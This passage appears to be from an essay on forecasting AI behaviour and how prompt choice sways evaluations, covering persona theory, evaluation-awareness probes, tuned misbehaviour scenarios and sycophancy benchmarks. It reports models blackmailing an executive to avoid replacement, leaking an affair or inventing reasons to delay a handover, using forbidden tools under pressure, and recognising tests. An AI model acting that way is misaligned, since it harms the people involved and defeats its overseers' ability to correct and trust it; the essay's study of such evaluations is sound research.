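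Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent than the larger Opus in every condition. The researchers measured how firmly a model sticks to one side by averaging 2 × |P − 0.5| over the dilemmas, where P is the share of attempts on which it chose a given side. The resulting index runs from 0 for even splits on every dilemma to 1 for complete consistency. Opus scored 0.34, 0.66 and 0.64 under the three access conditions, and Haiku scored 0.77, 0.85 and 0.76. In English, Opus scored 0.82 and Haiku 0.98. A forecast that Haiku would be more consistent would have been right each time, but a forecast of Opus's own score would have had to specify the program and the language.

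### The persona account

One explanation for why a request for Python formatting can make a model give malicious financial advice is that the prompt changes which character the model is writing as. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to earlier writers, in *The Persona Selection Model*. To continue text well, a language model has to learn how the people and fictional characters in it behave. Later training favours one character, a helpful Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

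In the persona selection model, training works like evidence. Each example makes characters who would have answered that way more probable and other characters less probable. A character who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious or subversive in other ways, so training on such code favours characters who misbehave generally. In the model's formal statement, training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant and the prompt narrows it further, so the theory does not assume a single character that stays the same in every context.

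This can be written as a simplified formula. Let w_k(x) be the probability that prompt x leads the model to write as character k, and q_k(x) the chance that this character shows the behaviour in the situation x describes. The elicitation probability is then

p(x) = Σ w_k(x) · q_k(x)

with the sum running over the characters. To take invented figures, suppose the ordinary Assistant deceives 0.1% of the time and a malicious character 50% of the time. If the malicious character has a weight of 0.1%, the overall probability is 0.15%. A cue that raises its weight to 10% raises the probability to about 5.1%, although neither character has changed. Someone who had studied only the ordinary Assistant would have described it correctly and still have been wrong about the model by a factor of about 50.

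A prediction about a model may be a prediction about its default character, in which case it will hold only while the model is in that character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this default inside three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They instructed each model to play 275 roles, recorded its average internal activity in each role, and calculated the main ways in which that activity differed between roles. In all three models, the roles differed most along a scale from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles such as reviewer and consultant. The default Assistant was almost at the consultant end of this scale.

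Lu and colleagues also pushed the internal activity away from the Assistant end, which made the models more likely to take on other identities. Because this was an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a correlation. Ordinary conversations could cause a similar drift. The models stayed near the default during coding and how-to questions, but drifted from it when users were emotionally vulnerable or asked about the model's own nature, which sometimes led to harmful replies. They conclude that training ties models only loosely to the Assistant. A test that uses only single messages would miss any drift that builds up over a conversation.

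Explicitly assigning a role has its own measurable effect. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) gave seven models 162 personas and compared the results with those for 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". On all five data sets, every model's answers varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases.

However, answering questions in character is easier than acting in character. *ANIMASK* (2026) compares a model's decisions as a character in simulated stories with its decisions without the persona. At about three-quarters of the decision points, the model's default action already fitted the persona. A model could describe its character accurately in an interview and then make the same decision as it did without the persona. Scores for expressing the character's traits were almost unrelated to how far the persona changed decisions, with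 rank correlations between −0.22 and +0.09. A prompt that assigns a new persona may therefore leave much of the model's default behaviour in place.

The persona account, used carelessly, can also explain any surprising result, because one can always say afterwards that the prompt must have selected a different character. This claim is testable only if something other than the behaviour identifies the character beforehand, as the internal measurements of Lu and colleagues might. Marks and colleagues themselves are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour the Assistant character explains.

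### When a change of behaviour is the right response

A large difference in behaviour between two prompts does not by itself show that a model is unstable or defective, because a model that never adapted to its situation would be useless, and in some cases dangerous. A good doctor speaks differently to a child and to a colleague, and a novelist who writes a liar's dialogue has not told a lie.

A shift in behaviour is a fault if the change in the prompt gives a well-behaved agent no reason to act differently. Neither a request for Python formatting nor a fishing trip is a reason to give malicious advice, so the shifts that Dubiński and colleagues found are faults, even if they are regular. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) found that instructions can push small models towards particular judgments of the same material, for instance when a prompt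 directs attention to contradictions between two sentences. Whether the sentences contradict each other doesn't depend on the instruction, so such a push can be predictable and still produce errors.

Pressure is harder to judge. An urgent deadline is a good reason to work faster or drop optional steps, and models that used the forbidden tool most often justified it by the importance of the task. But the instructions had ruled out that tool and explained the harm. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use it, the models answered no in more than 99% of cases on average, so misunderstanding the rule does not explain the misuse. Messages saying that oversight was weakening and detection was unlikely increased misuse, as the other kinds of pressure did, though they give an honest agent no reason to break a rule. The new tool names gave little more reason, since the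 warning was still there.

Apollo's strong instruction is a borderline case. A model told that nothing else matters has some reason to put its goal first, because following instructions is part of its job. It is doubtful whether the instruction also permits deceiving the people it works for, and a reasonable tester could count the result as excessive obedience or as a dangerous propensity. The effect of language is also disputable. The right balance between candour and tact may differ between a Korean and an American office, so some difference in the answers could be appropriate. A difference that depends on which program delivered the question is much harder to defend.

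The objection is right that not all variation is a flaw, but a forecast still needs to account for the situation. If a model lies only when asked to play a liar, its rate of false statements still depends on how many users ask for that. The formula separates the two sources of change. A sensible response to circumstances changes q_k(x), the behaviour of a given character, and a forecaster can often predict it by asking what such a character would do. A stray cue that changes w_k(x) brings in a different character for no good reason, which is hard to predict from common sense.

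### What to average and what to weight

Different wordings of one request are attempts to measure the same thing, so their average is meaningful. If the wordings are faithful, nobody needs to know exactly how often users choose each one. Different situations can't be averaged this way, because the overall rate depends on how often each situation occurs. For example, the average of Gemini 2.0 Flash's rates without pressure and with full pressure is about 41%. That figure describes neither condition, and it would be correct overall only if half of the model's work involved full pressure.

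How common pressure is can even determine which of two models looks safer. Suppose a share s of scenarios involves the full sequence of pressure and the rest involves none. Gemini 2.0 Flash's overall misuse rate in percent is then 3.7 + 74.1s. For OpenAI's o3-mini, which went from 15.6% to 33.2%, it is 15.6 + 17.6s. The two rates are equal when s is about 0.21, so Gemini 2.0 Flash misuses the tool less often only if pressure is rarer than that. Anyone forecasting how the models compare therefore has to specify the two situations and how common each is.

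Some prompts that look like rewordings affect behaviour as a new situation would, as the renamed tools and the Python format did. Testers can catch some of them by reporting the rate for each wording before averaging. If one wording gives a very different rate from the rest, it needs its own entry and weight. For the GPT-4o model trained on 20% insecure code, the overall rate on the eight test questions would be at most about 0.6% if 1% of prompts asked for the Python format, but between 2.2% and 2.6% if 10% did, as they might in a product for programmers.

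## Can whoever chooses the prompts choose the verdict?

If a forecast doesn't specify its prompts, whoever tests it has to choose them, and that choice can decide whether the forecast turns out right. This happens when the model's rate of misbehaviour is above the forecast's threshold on some reasonable prompts and below it on others. If the model misbehaves almost always, or almost never, on every prompt a tester might plausibly pick, the choice doesn't affect the result.

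Testers can bias a verdict without being dishonest. A researcher who studies a rare failure may revise a scenario until the failure appears. A developer may train its next model on situations like the ones that caused trouble, which makes the old test easy to pass.

### Picking three prompts out of thirty

In an invented example, a forecaster predicts that a model will deceive its users more than 15% of the time, and a tester writes 30 reasonable prompts. The prompts' elicitation probabilities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 20% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If every prompt counts equally, the rate is 20% and the forecast is right.

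Suppose the tester reports only three of the prompts. In a set of 30 draws from a normal distribution, the three highest average about 1.67 standard deviations above the mean. The three highest results therefore average 20 + 1.67 × 10, or about 37%, and the three lowest average about 3%. Depending on which three prompts the tester reports, the forecast either succeeds or fails by a wide margin, although the model is the same and every reported number is correct.

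A tester can get an average below 15% without picking the most extreme prompts. Of the 4,060 ways to choose three prompts from 30, roughly 700 give such an average. A tester who wrote prompts one at a time and stopped at the first with a probability below 15% would need about three attempts on average.

How far a tester can sway the verdict by choosing prompts depends mostly on how much results vary between prompts. Blumer and colleagues found standard deviations of roughly 3 to 10 points between paraphrases of one question. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the three lowest results in the example would average 15%, so a tester who picked those prompts could barely make the forecast fail. The number of candidate prompts matters less. With 300 prompts instead of 30, and the original 10-point spread, the top three would average about 46%.

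Across the five wordings that Gan and colleagues used, no model's agreement with stereotypes varied by more than 14 points. Choosing among those wordings could therefore reverse a forecast about a model only if the forecast's threshold fell within that model's range of scores.

For some models, even a change of situation makes little difference. *From 8B to Frontier* reports tests in which models could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die. DeepSeek V3.2 took the harmful option in 94%, 98% and 100% of cases, and safety instructions lowered the rate only to 73%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 0–1% in every condition, including one in which they were told that no human would review their actions. A forecast of "above 15%" would therefore be right for DeepSeek V3.2 and wrong for the other two, whichever of these conditions was used to test it.

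### The parallel with p-hacking

Choosing prompts to get a particular verdict resembles p-hacking, which means trying different ways of selecting or analysing data until a result counts as statistically significant. *Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) applies the idea to prompts, using "prompt-hacking" to mean adjusting prompts until a model produces the desired output. It also proposes the term "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes) for changing prompts until the results agree with a hypothesis the researcher already holds.

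Their article is an opinion piece, without experiments, about scientists who use language models to analyse data. They advise those scientists to avoid language models for most analyses. Someone testing how a model behaves has to prompt it, so cannot follow that advice. The article's description of the temptation still applies, particularly the warning that researchers may adjust prompts selectively without realising it.

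Unlike a p-hacked result, which is often a chance pattern that disappears when someone repeats the experiment with new data, a result from selected prompts can be reproduced. If someone repeats the test with the three prompts that had the highest deception rates in the example above, the model will deceive about 37% of the time again. That figure is correct for those prompts, but it is a mistake to treat it as the model's rate over all reasonable prompts. Repeating a test with the same prompts therefore can't reveal that the tester selected them. To find out, another team would have to write new prompts or see the ones that the first team tried and discarded.

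### An experiment in which the framing decided the trend

The choice of prompts can affect a scientific conclusion as well as a single rate. Researchers disagree about whether larger models have more *evaluation awareness*, which means identifying a situation as a test, correctly or not. Some try to measure it from the model's internal activity instead of its answers. They take the average activity on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity, called a probe direction. If it captures evaluation awareness, activity on test-like texts should lie further along it than activity on ordinary requests.

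The method doesn't specify which words to use to announce the test or describe ordinary use. To test whether the choice matters, Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six framings of each kind and paired every test framing with every ordinary-use framing, making 36 pairs. The task text was identical throughout, so only the framings could make the resulting directions differ.

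Noël then scored each direction on 400 other items, some from tests and some from real user requests. The score is based on the chance that a randomly chosen test item lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen user request. It is the greatest distance of that chance from 0.5 at any layer of the model, so it runs from 0 (no separation) to 0.5 (perfect separation).

The main comparison used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In all the results below, the test framing describes a trial that supervisors are watching, and only the description of ordinary use changes.

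| Description of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent framing would conclude that awareness grows with size, and one using the private chat would conclude that it shrinks. Across all 36 pairs, the correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

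That last fact is weaker evidence than it may seem. Correlations run from −1 to +1, so Noël's range would include nearly any published result. With only four models, chance can also produce large correlations of either sign. Noël calculated that if the trends were pure noise, all six test framings would have an 83% chance of giving both positive and negative correlations, as they did.

Better evidence that the framings mattered comes from splitting the 400 scoring items in half and calculating the trend for each framing pair on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after correcting for the smaller number of items in each half. Noise in the items would not produce that agreement, so the framings had repeatable effects. Noël also found both positive and negative trends in two other families of open models, Qwen3 and OLMo-2. About two-thirds of the framing pairs gave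 a positive trend for Qwen3, and 83% did for OLMo-2, so a researcher using one pair would be more likely to find a positive trend but could easily find a negative one.

The directions themselves also depended on the framing. Noël compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two directions built from the same framing pair but different task texts had a similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions built from different framing pairs.

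Consistent differences between the four models accounted for 0.8% of the variation in scores. Most of the rest came from prompt-by-model interactions, meaning that the models' ranking changed with the framing, so adding scoring items would hardly help. Noël used a reliability coefficient from 0 to 1, which is higher when repeating the measurement would give the same ranking. It was 0.018 for a single framing pair. Unlimited scoring items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

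The framing may also have influenced which models researchers chose to study. One of the two earlier studies left the Qwen family out of its main analysis because the smaller Qwen models scored unusually high. In Noël's experiment, the small Qwen models outscored the large ones under 18 of the 36 framing pairs, so a different framing might have removed the reason for leaving them out.

Technical choices gave researchers even more freedom. Noël wrote 12 versions of the scoring procedure, all consistent with a published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variation. Noël also admits moving a threshold after seeing the data. The first analysis required trends to have the same sign in both halves at least 75% of the time, but they did so only 70% of the time. A revised analysis covered only the steepest quarter of the trends, with a cutoff of 90%, and reached the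 opposite conclusion. The final paper drops that criterion and relies on the correlation between the halves.

The experiment shows that framing could reverse such a trend, but not that it caused the disagreement between the two published studies. Those studies tested different models and had only the Gemma and Llama families in common, in different generations. When Noël corrected the positive result for the advantage of picking the best layer, it fell only from +0.60 to +0.56. Nobody has rerun the original studies with each other's prompts.

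The 0.8% figure should not be applied to other models or measures. It comes from four small models in one family, and the reliability coefficient for a single framing varied from 0.012 to 0.263 across the three families. The score also measures internal activity, which can change without any change in behaviour.

A direction that separates the test items from the user requests may be a poor measure of awareness. Only the test items were multiple-choice questions, so a simple program that looked only at which words appeared could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. A direction that detected only this format would also score well.

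Behaviour was steadier in the experiment by Gan and colleagues, where most of the wordings ranked the models in nearly the same order. But those prompts were rewordings of each other, whereas a private chat and an agent's task are different situations. So we can't tell from the two experiments whether behaviour is less sensitive than probe scores to the same change of prompt.

### Tuning a scenario until the model misbehaves

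Some misbehaviour is so rare that researchers have to look for prompts that produce it. Järviniemi and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, typically saw none in the first versions of their scenarios, so they revised the scenarios until some appeared. This is a reasonable way to show that a model's safeguards can fail, but it becomes a problem when researchers use the same tuned scenario to explain why the safeguards fail.

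The general error is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes it as using the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. In its example, researchers give a treatment that doesn't change the average firing rate of a group of neurons. They then divide the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the quiet ones became more active. Random variation alone can produce this pattern, because a neuron that was unusually quiet at first will probably be closer to its normal level the next time.

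The same thing can happen with prompts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misbehaves 10% of the time in a certain kind of scenario, whether or not the scenario includes a threat to shut it down. A researcher writes 20 versions with a threat, runs each 10 times, and keeps the version with the most misbehaviour. On average, that version will show about three cases in its 10 runs, by luck. If the researcher then deletes the threat and runs that version another 10 times, the expected number is one, so the threat will seem to have tripled the rate even though it had no effect.

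Running the tuned version again with the threat still in place would reveal this mistake, because its rate would also fall to about 10%. But a rerun may not be enough if the versions really do differ and the best one has a true rate of 30% because its details happen to work well together. Almost any change to it might then lower the rate, whether the change removed the threat, moved the deadline or altered the company's business. To show that the threat in particular matters, the researcher would have to compare removing it with other changes of similar size.

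Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing each revision on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, rather than tuning only the combination they expected to cause the most misbehaviour. They believe this protects their comparisons between features, but they warn that the scenarios may still not represent ordinary use.

They also point out that a high rate of a behaviour in a purpose-built scenario can have two different explanations. A model that resists shutdown, for example, may have a general tendency towards self-preservation. Or the scenario may work because suitably crafted text can push a language model into almost any behaviour, in which case the result isn't specific to self-preservation.

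### The dispute over Agentic Misalignment

A prominent test of this kind is Anthropic's 2025 study Agentic Misalignment. In its most famous scenario, a model working as an email agent for a fictional company learns from the emails that the company plans to replace it and that an executive is having an affair. Models from many developers resorted to blackmail without being told to, and Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs.

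The researchers had tuned the scenario to produce this kind of behaviour, in particular by limiting the model's options so that it could not easily find a compromise. The dispute is about what a failure in such a scenario reveals.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that the blackmail scenario reveals little about how likely models are to resort to blackmail in real use, because nobody knows whether they would do so in a less contrived situation. They compare research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger in scenarios that lead a model towards the behaviour under study.

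Summerfield and colleagues also think that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. In some experiments, researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down. The model sometimes follows the first instruction, which researchers may describe as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and that another is better. If the model is just as inconsistent about desserts, the shutdown result shows difficulty with conflicting instructions rather than a desire to survive.

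A member of the Anthropic team agreed with much of this criticism but argued that the evidence needed depends on the research aim. Measuring a propensity requires controls, because researchers can get a model to show almost any tendency by instructing it to. Controls matter less for showing a capability, and least for red teaming, which needs only one counterexample to the claim that a model always behaves as its developer intends.

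On this view, the blackmail scenario was red teaming. Anthropic had trained its models not to do such things even in strange situations, and the training failed even though nobody had asked for the harmful act. Summerfield and colleagues had written that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they crafted the scenario to encourage blackmail. The team member objected that the researchers had stated prominently and repeatedly that the study's scenarios were unrealistic.

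*Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the study differently, citing the high rates of blackmail in models from every major provider as evidence against p-hacking. This consistency rules out a lucky run or a quirk of one model. But the researchers' main choice was the scenario, which was the same for every model. Models trained on much of the same text may well respond to it in the same way, so their agreement doesn't show that the scenario represents other situations.

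Another critic found the scenario so bizarre that it was unclear what real situation it was supposed to represent. For the result to matter in practice, a real event would have to give a model similar inputs, the model would have to respond similarly, and the response would have to cause harm. The study did not describe such a chain of events. The critic also suspected that the model had departed from its usual character to continue what it took to be a story about an AI threatened with replacement.

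The critic then rewrote the scenario to make it more realistic. In the new versions, the company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to another developer's model, the employees behaved more professionally, and the schedule was less rushed. Across three versions with 10 runs each, Opus 4 committed blackmail only once. In only about half of the runs, however, it accepted the change without trying to undermine it. In others it leaked the affair to colleagues or invented technical reasons for delaying the change. In its written reasoning, it often described the change as its own death. The critic had expected better behaviour and found these results more alarming than the original ones.

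A further edit reversed that impression. The critic took one of the new versions and deleted the system prompt passage that told the model to analyse its situation and what it implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. In 10 more runs, the model never reasoned about self-preservation and generally tried to help the change succeed. If the model still had a 50% chance of resisting in each run, the chance of seeing no resistance in 10 runs would be about 1 in 1,000. Deleting the same passage from the original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

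These were quick, informal experiments on one model, and the critic adjusted the scenarios along the way, but they still show how much the choice of prompt can matter. Someone could use real results to call Opus 4 dangerous by reporting the original scenario, or safe by reporting the realistic version without the passage about goals.

The study's evidence supports the existence claim that its defenders make. It refutes the idea that the safety training of the time would reliably stop a model from blackmailing people without being told to. This holds even if the model was playing a role, because an agent with access to email can do real damage while it believes it is in a story. The critic's doubt about whether the behaviour was wrong carries more weight for milder acts, such as warning colleagues about a compromised executive, than for blackmail.

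Summerfield and colleagues are right that the 96% figure can't support a forecast about ordinary offices, because it is a rate over a very narrow input distribution and nobody measured how often real agents face anything similar. But their objection doesn't show that the rate in ordinary use is low. The critic's results suggest that an innocent-looking instruction could sometimes cause trouble in a more realistic setting. Hopman and colleagues, however, found that passages from the system prompts of real agent products rarely produced scheming.

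None of this evidence settles whether the models have a general drive for self-preservation. The original scenario, the rewritten versions and the deleted passage are all compatible with either a model that values its own survival in some contexts or one that follows the cues of a familiar kind of story. Distinguishing between them would require scenarios in which the two would behave differently.

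### Tests that are too easy to pass

The choice of prompts can also make a model look safer than it is. In *From 8B to Frontier*, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B never committed blackmail, but it leaked secrets 49% of the time and allowed a person to die 11% of the time. A developer who tested only for blackmail would have reported a perfect record. The model may have been too weak to work out how to blackmail someone, which would make the zero even less informative about its propensities.

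Even a scenario designed to cause failures can be too easy for some models. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, developed new scenarios by repeatedly testing and revising them on certain models. They warn that a low failure rate for another model could mean only that they didn't find the version most likely to make that model fail. A ranking based on such scenarios may partly reflect which models the researchers used to develop them.

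Once a test is well known, developers can train models to pass it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the Agentic Misalignment tests and never blackmailed anyone in them. The models may now behave better in general, or the training may have worked mainly on the tested situations.

Anthropic's experiments show that training a model on situations similar to a test can make the test result misleading. Training on prompts very similar to the test greatly reduced blackmail but didn't improve the results of a separate, broader assessment of the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models.

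Other training gave better evidence of a general improvement. Anthropic wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, whereas in the test the model itself faces the dilemma and has to act. An experimental model trained on these conversations improved as much on the test as one trained on 28 times as much data resembling the test, and it also did better on the broader assessment. The improvement is hard to explain as a memorised response to one scenario, because the test prompts were so different from the training examples.

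A model may also pass because it recognises the test. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2025, it declined to report full results for the blackmail scenario and two related ones, in which a model could attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three, the model had often said that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that it recognised the tests even when it didn't mention them, and did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Haiku 4.5 is the first Claude model in the run of perfect scores, so the run starts with a result that Anthropic considered unreliable. A forecast that Haiku 4.5 would not commit blackmail would have passed this test, but the result would be weak evidence of how the model would behave in an office where nothing suggested a test.

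## What must a prediction say about its inputs, and who should fix them?

Both sides need to agree on how to choose prompts before the test, and preferably before the model exists, so that a tester can't pick prompts to suit a verdict. Afterwards, each side may know which prompts would help its case. Before two people can score the prediction that "the next model will be sycophantic", for example, they have to settle at least nine things about the test.

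### What a complete prediction specifies

The *unit* is what counts as one case, such as a reply, a conversation or, for an agent, a whole run of a task. Suppose each of a model's replies has an independent 2% chance of flattering the user. About a third of its 20-reply conversations will then contain some flattery (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). If a prediction sets a threshold of 15% but doesn't state the unit, both sides can claim to be right, because the rate is below the threshold when counted by reply and above it when counted by conversation.

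The *population and its weights* can matter just as much. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the main results of an Anthropic study of sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A prediction of "more than 15%" would have been wrong for the whole collection but right for either of those topics. The overall figure could also rise without any change in the model if more people asked about relationships.

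Testers usually drop some prompts or answers, so they need a rule for what to exclude. If a model refuses to answer 40% of the time and flatters the user 12% of the time, its flattery rate is 12% with refusals included and 20% without them. Either choice can be reasonable, but a tester who makes it after seeing the answers can decide whether the prediction counts as correct.

A prediction needs to quote the *system prompt and tools* exactly, since even a tool's name can change how often a model misuses it. If a chatbot stores memories of its users, those are part of the prompt too. The prediction should also name the company that runs the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that different providers may serve the same model with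 materially different capabilities.

A prediction needs to specify the language of its inputs separately because Won and colleagues found that a model can choose differently in Korean and English. If the prediction covers several languages, it needs to give a weight for each.

*Sampling settings* include the temperature, how long the model may reason, and how many answers the tester takes for each prompt. The number of answers matters because a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply in one of thousands of attempts, as Angell and colleagues found.

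The *time window* must specify which release counts as "the next model". Otherwise a forecaster can dismiss a well-behaved release as a minor update and wait for a worse one. It must also include dates for the test, because providers sometimes change how they run a model after its release, and its users change too.

The *grader* is the person or program that decides whether an answer shows the behaviour. With sycophancy, the two sides may disagree about what counts. SycEval, a benchmark that challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions, found an overall sycophancy rate near 58%, according to the summary in *PARROT* (2025). Most of those cases were changes from a wrong answer to a right one. A grader that counted only the cases where the model abandoned a right answer would get a much lower rate from the same transcripts.

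Different tests of sycophancy are also only weakly related. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of another benchmark, Syco-bench, which test behaviours such as taking the user's side and accepting a user's delusions. A possible explanation comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), which reports that sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise correspond to different directions in a model's internal activity, and that researchers can change one without disrupting the other. A developer could therefore stop a model from endorsing false beliefs without reducing its flattery.

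Even a carefully validated measure can give results that depend on the subject of the conversation. In an experiment with *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the gap in scores between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one was larger in conversations about moral questions than in personal conversations.

Graders make mistakes, too. If a grader catches a share s of the sycophantic answers and wrongly flags a share f of the others, a true rate of r appears as

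r · s + (1 − r) · f

If a grader detects 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others, a true rate of 12% appears as 15.2%, and a prediction of "more than 15%" would be counted as correct. The forecaster must therefore say whether the prediction concerns the grader's raw count or a figure corrected for known errors.

Lastly, the *summary* turns many results into one number. A mean suits claims about typical use, and the worst of n answers suits claims about rare failures. A quantile, such as the rate that 90% of topics stay below, describes how widely results vary. In Anthropic's study, the prediction "sycophancy will stay below 10%" would have been correct for the mean but not for the worst topic.

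### Lists, generators and real conversations

A forecaster can define the population of prompts by listing them all, by writing a procedure that generates them, or by sampling prompts that real users have written.

A list of prompts is the most exact way to specify a prediction's inputs. Anyone can read all the prompts before agreeing to the test, and every model gets the same ones. SycoDrift, the benchmark in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), gives each model the same context and final question, so researchers can compare models case by case. It also labels users' claims, including whether they are valid, so the grader can tell deserved agreement from sycophancy.

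A published list is easy to game because a developer can train a model on those exact prompts, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the web. A list also becomes less useful as models improve, since it can't distinguish between models that all score close to perfect.

A model may do well on a list of questions it has never seen if the questions hint at the expected answer. The Animal Welfare Alignment Newsletter gives an example from ANIMA, a test of concern for animals. A traveller to Thailand asks whether to choose an elephant trek or an elephant sanctuary. The newsletter argues that people who compare the two are nearly always making the case for sanctuaries, so a model can give the approved answer just by completing a familiar pattern. In a single trial, DeepSeek v3's reasoning described the question as a common dilemma for tourists and inferred that the user wanted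 help making an ethical choice.

That reasoning doesn't show that DeepSeek suspected a test. A real tourist who asked the same question would presumably get the same answer, so the item could fairly be used in a prediction about travel advice. It is much weaker evidence of what an agent would do if a user asked it to book a cheap day out and never mentioned animal welfare. For predictions like that, the newsletter recommends longer conversations and agent tasks, which are more realistic but cost considerably more to run.

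A generator combines parts, such as message templates and topics, into far more prompts than anyone could write by hand. The forecaster can draw new prompts for each test and balance the parts so that every topic appears in every kind of message. But whoever writes the generator still chooses how much weight each part gets, some combinations may be prompts no user would write, and a developer can train on a generator's output as easily as on a fixed list of prompts. The generator also becomes outdated when people start using models for tasks it doesn't include.

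A sample of real conversations shows how common each situation is, so nobody has to guess the weights. Anthropic sorted 37,657 requests for guidance into nine topics and found that more than three-quarters concerned health, careers, relationships or money. However, the developer usually controls such data and could pick a favourable month or a convenient definition of "guidance". Outsiders can't check the data because the conversations are private. The sample also goes out of date as users change what they ask for, and every user message after the first in a conversation is partly a response to an older model. Despite these problems, OpenAI has used real traffic for a pre-registered forecast.

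### IssueBench: a generator built from real requests

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models favour one side when people ask for help writing about political issues. Most earlier studies used multiple-choice questions, which look little like people's actual requests. *IssueBench* instead generates its prompts from parts of real conversations.

The researchers collected 1.77 million opening messages from five sets of real conversations. They removed non-English messages and those clearly unrelated to politics or writing, such as programming requests, which left about 408,000. GPT-4 picked out 32,100 messages about political issues, and a clustering program sorted 19,600 of these into 396 groups. The researchers discarded groups of spam, very toxic prompts and other unsuitable material, and extracted one issue from each remaining group. This left 212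 issues, each in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

To make the templates, four annotators took 8,700 real requests for writing help and replaced the issue in each with a placeholder. They removed words that favoured a side but kept everything else, including spelling mistakes such as "poeem". They produced 5,362 templates, 3,916 of them distinct. Combining each distinct template with the three versions of each of the 212 issues gives 2,490,576 prompts.

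Röttger and colleagues used 1,000 of the templates to test eight models available in November 2024, sampling five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 1. One of the eight, Llama-3.1-70B, also graded all the answers, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely in favour to entirely against. When they compared its grades with people's on 500 answers, it almost never mistook support for opposition, but it often confused answers entirely on one side with answers mostly on that side.

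They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its answers received the same grade. Every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the neutrally worded issues, and GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212, or 85%. But on 69 of those 180 its stance was neutral, so it leaned one way on only 111 issues, or 52%. A prediction that GPT-4o-mini would "have a consistent stance on most issues" would have been right by a wide margin, while a prediction that it would "take sides on most issues" would only just have been right. The rule can also miss a clear tendency. If 30% of the answers are entirely in favour and 30% mostly in favour, neither grade reaches half, although 60% of the answers lean the same way.

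The eight models gave very similar results. The main exceptions concerned Chinese politics, where the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-72B was less critical than the others. A forecaster who simply guessed that another model of that generation would match them would probably have done well on most issues. A forecast has to do better than that guess to count as evidence of special insight.

IssueBench takes its issues and templates from real requests, but its rates don't describe real use because every issue counts equally, even though the groups of messages behind them ranged in size from 15 to 540. Removing duplicate templates likewise gave a phrase that many people used the same weight as one that a single person used. Equal weights suit the researchers' purpose of studying each issue separately. Someone forecasting how often users will receive one-sided text would need to restore the original frequencies,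 and even those describe only the opening messages of English-speaking users in five collections.

A developer could download the templates and train a model to stay neutral on all of them. Testers can respond by adding issues or templates, since the design lets them change one part without rebuilding the rest. They could also repeat the whole process with more recent conversations.

### A prediction that two opponents could score

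Here is one way to turn "the next model will be sycophantic" into a prediction that a believer and a sceptic could settle. The company and all the figures are invented.

| Part | Agreed wording |
|---|---|
| Model and time window | The first new chat model that Company X sells to the public after 1 January 2027. Testing takes place within 30 days of its release. If there is no release by 31 December 2027, the prediction is void. |
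| Unit | One conversation with two user messages. The user first describes a plan that contains a serious factual error and asks for an opinion. After the model replies, the user insists that the plan is sound but gives no new argument. |
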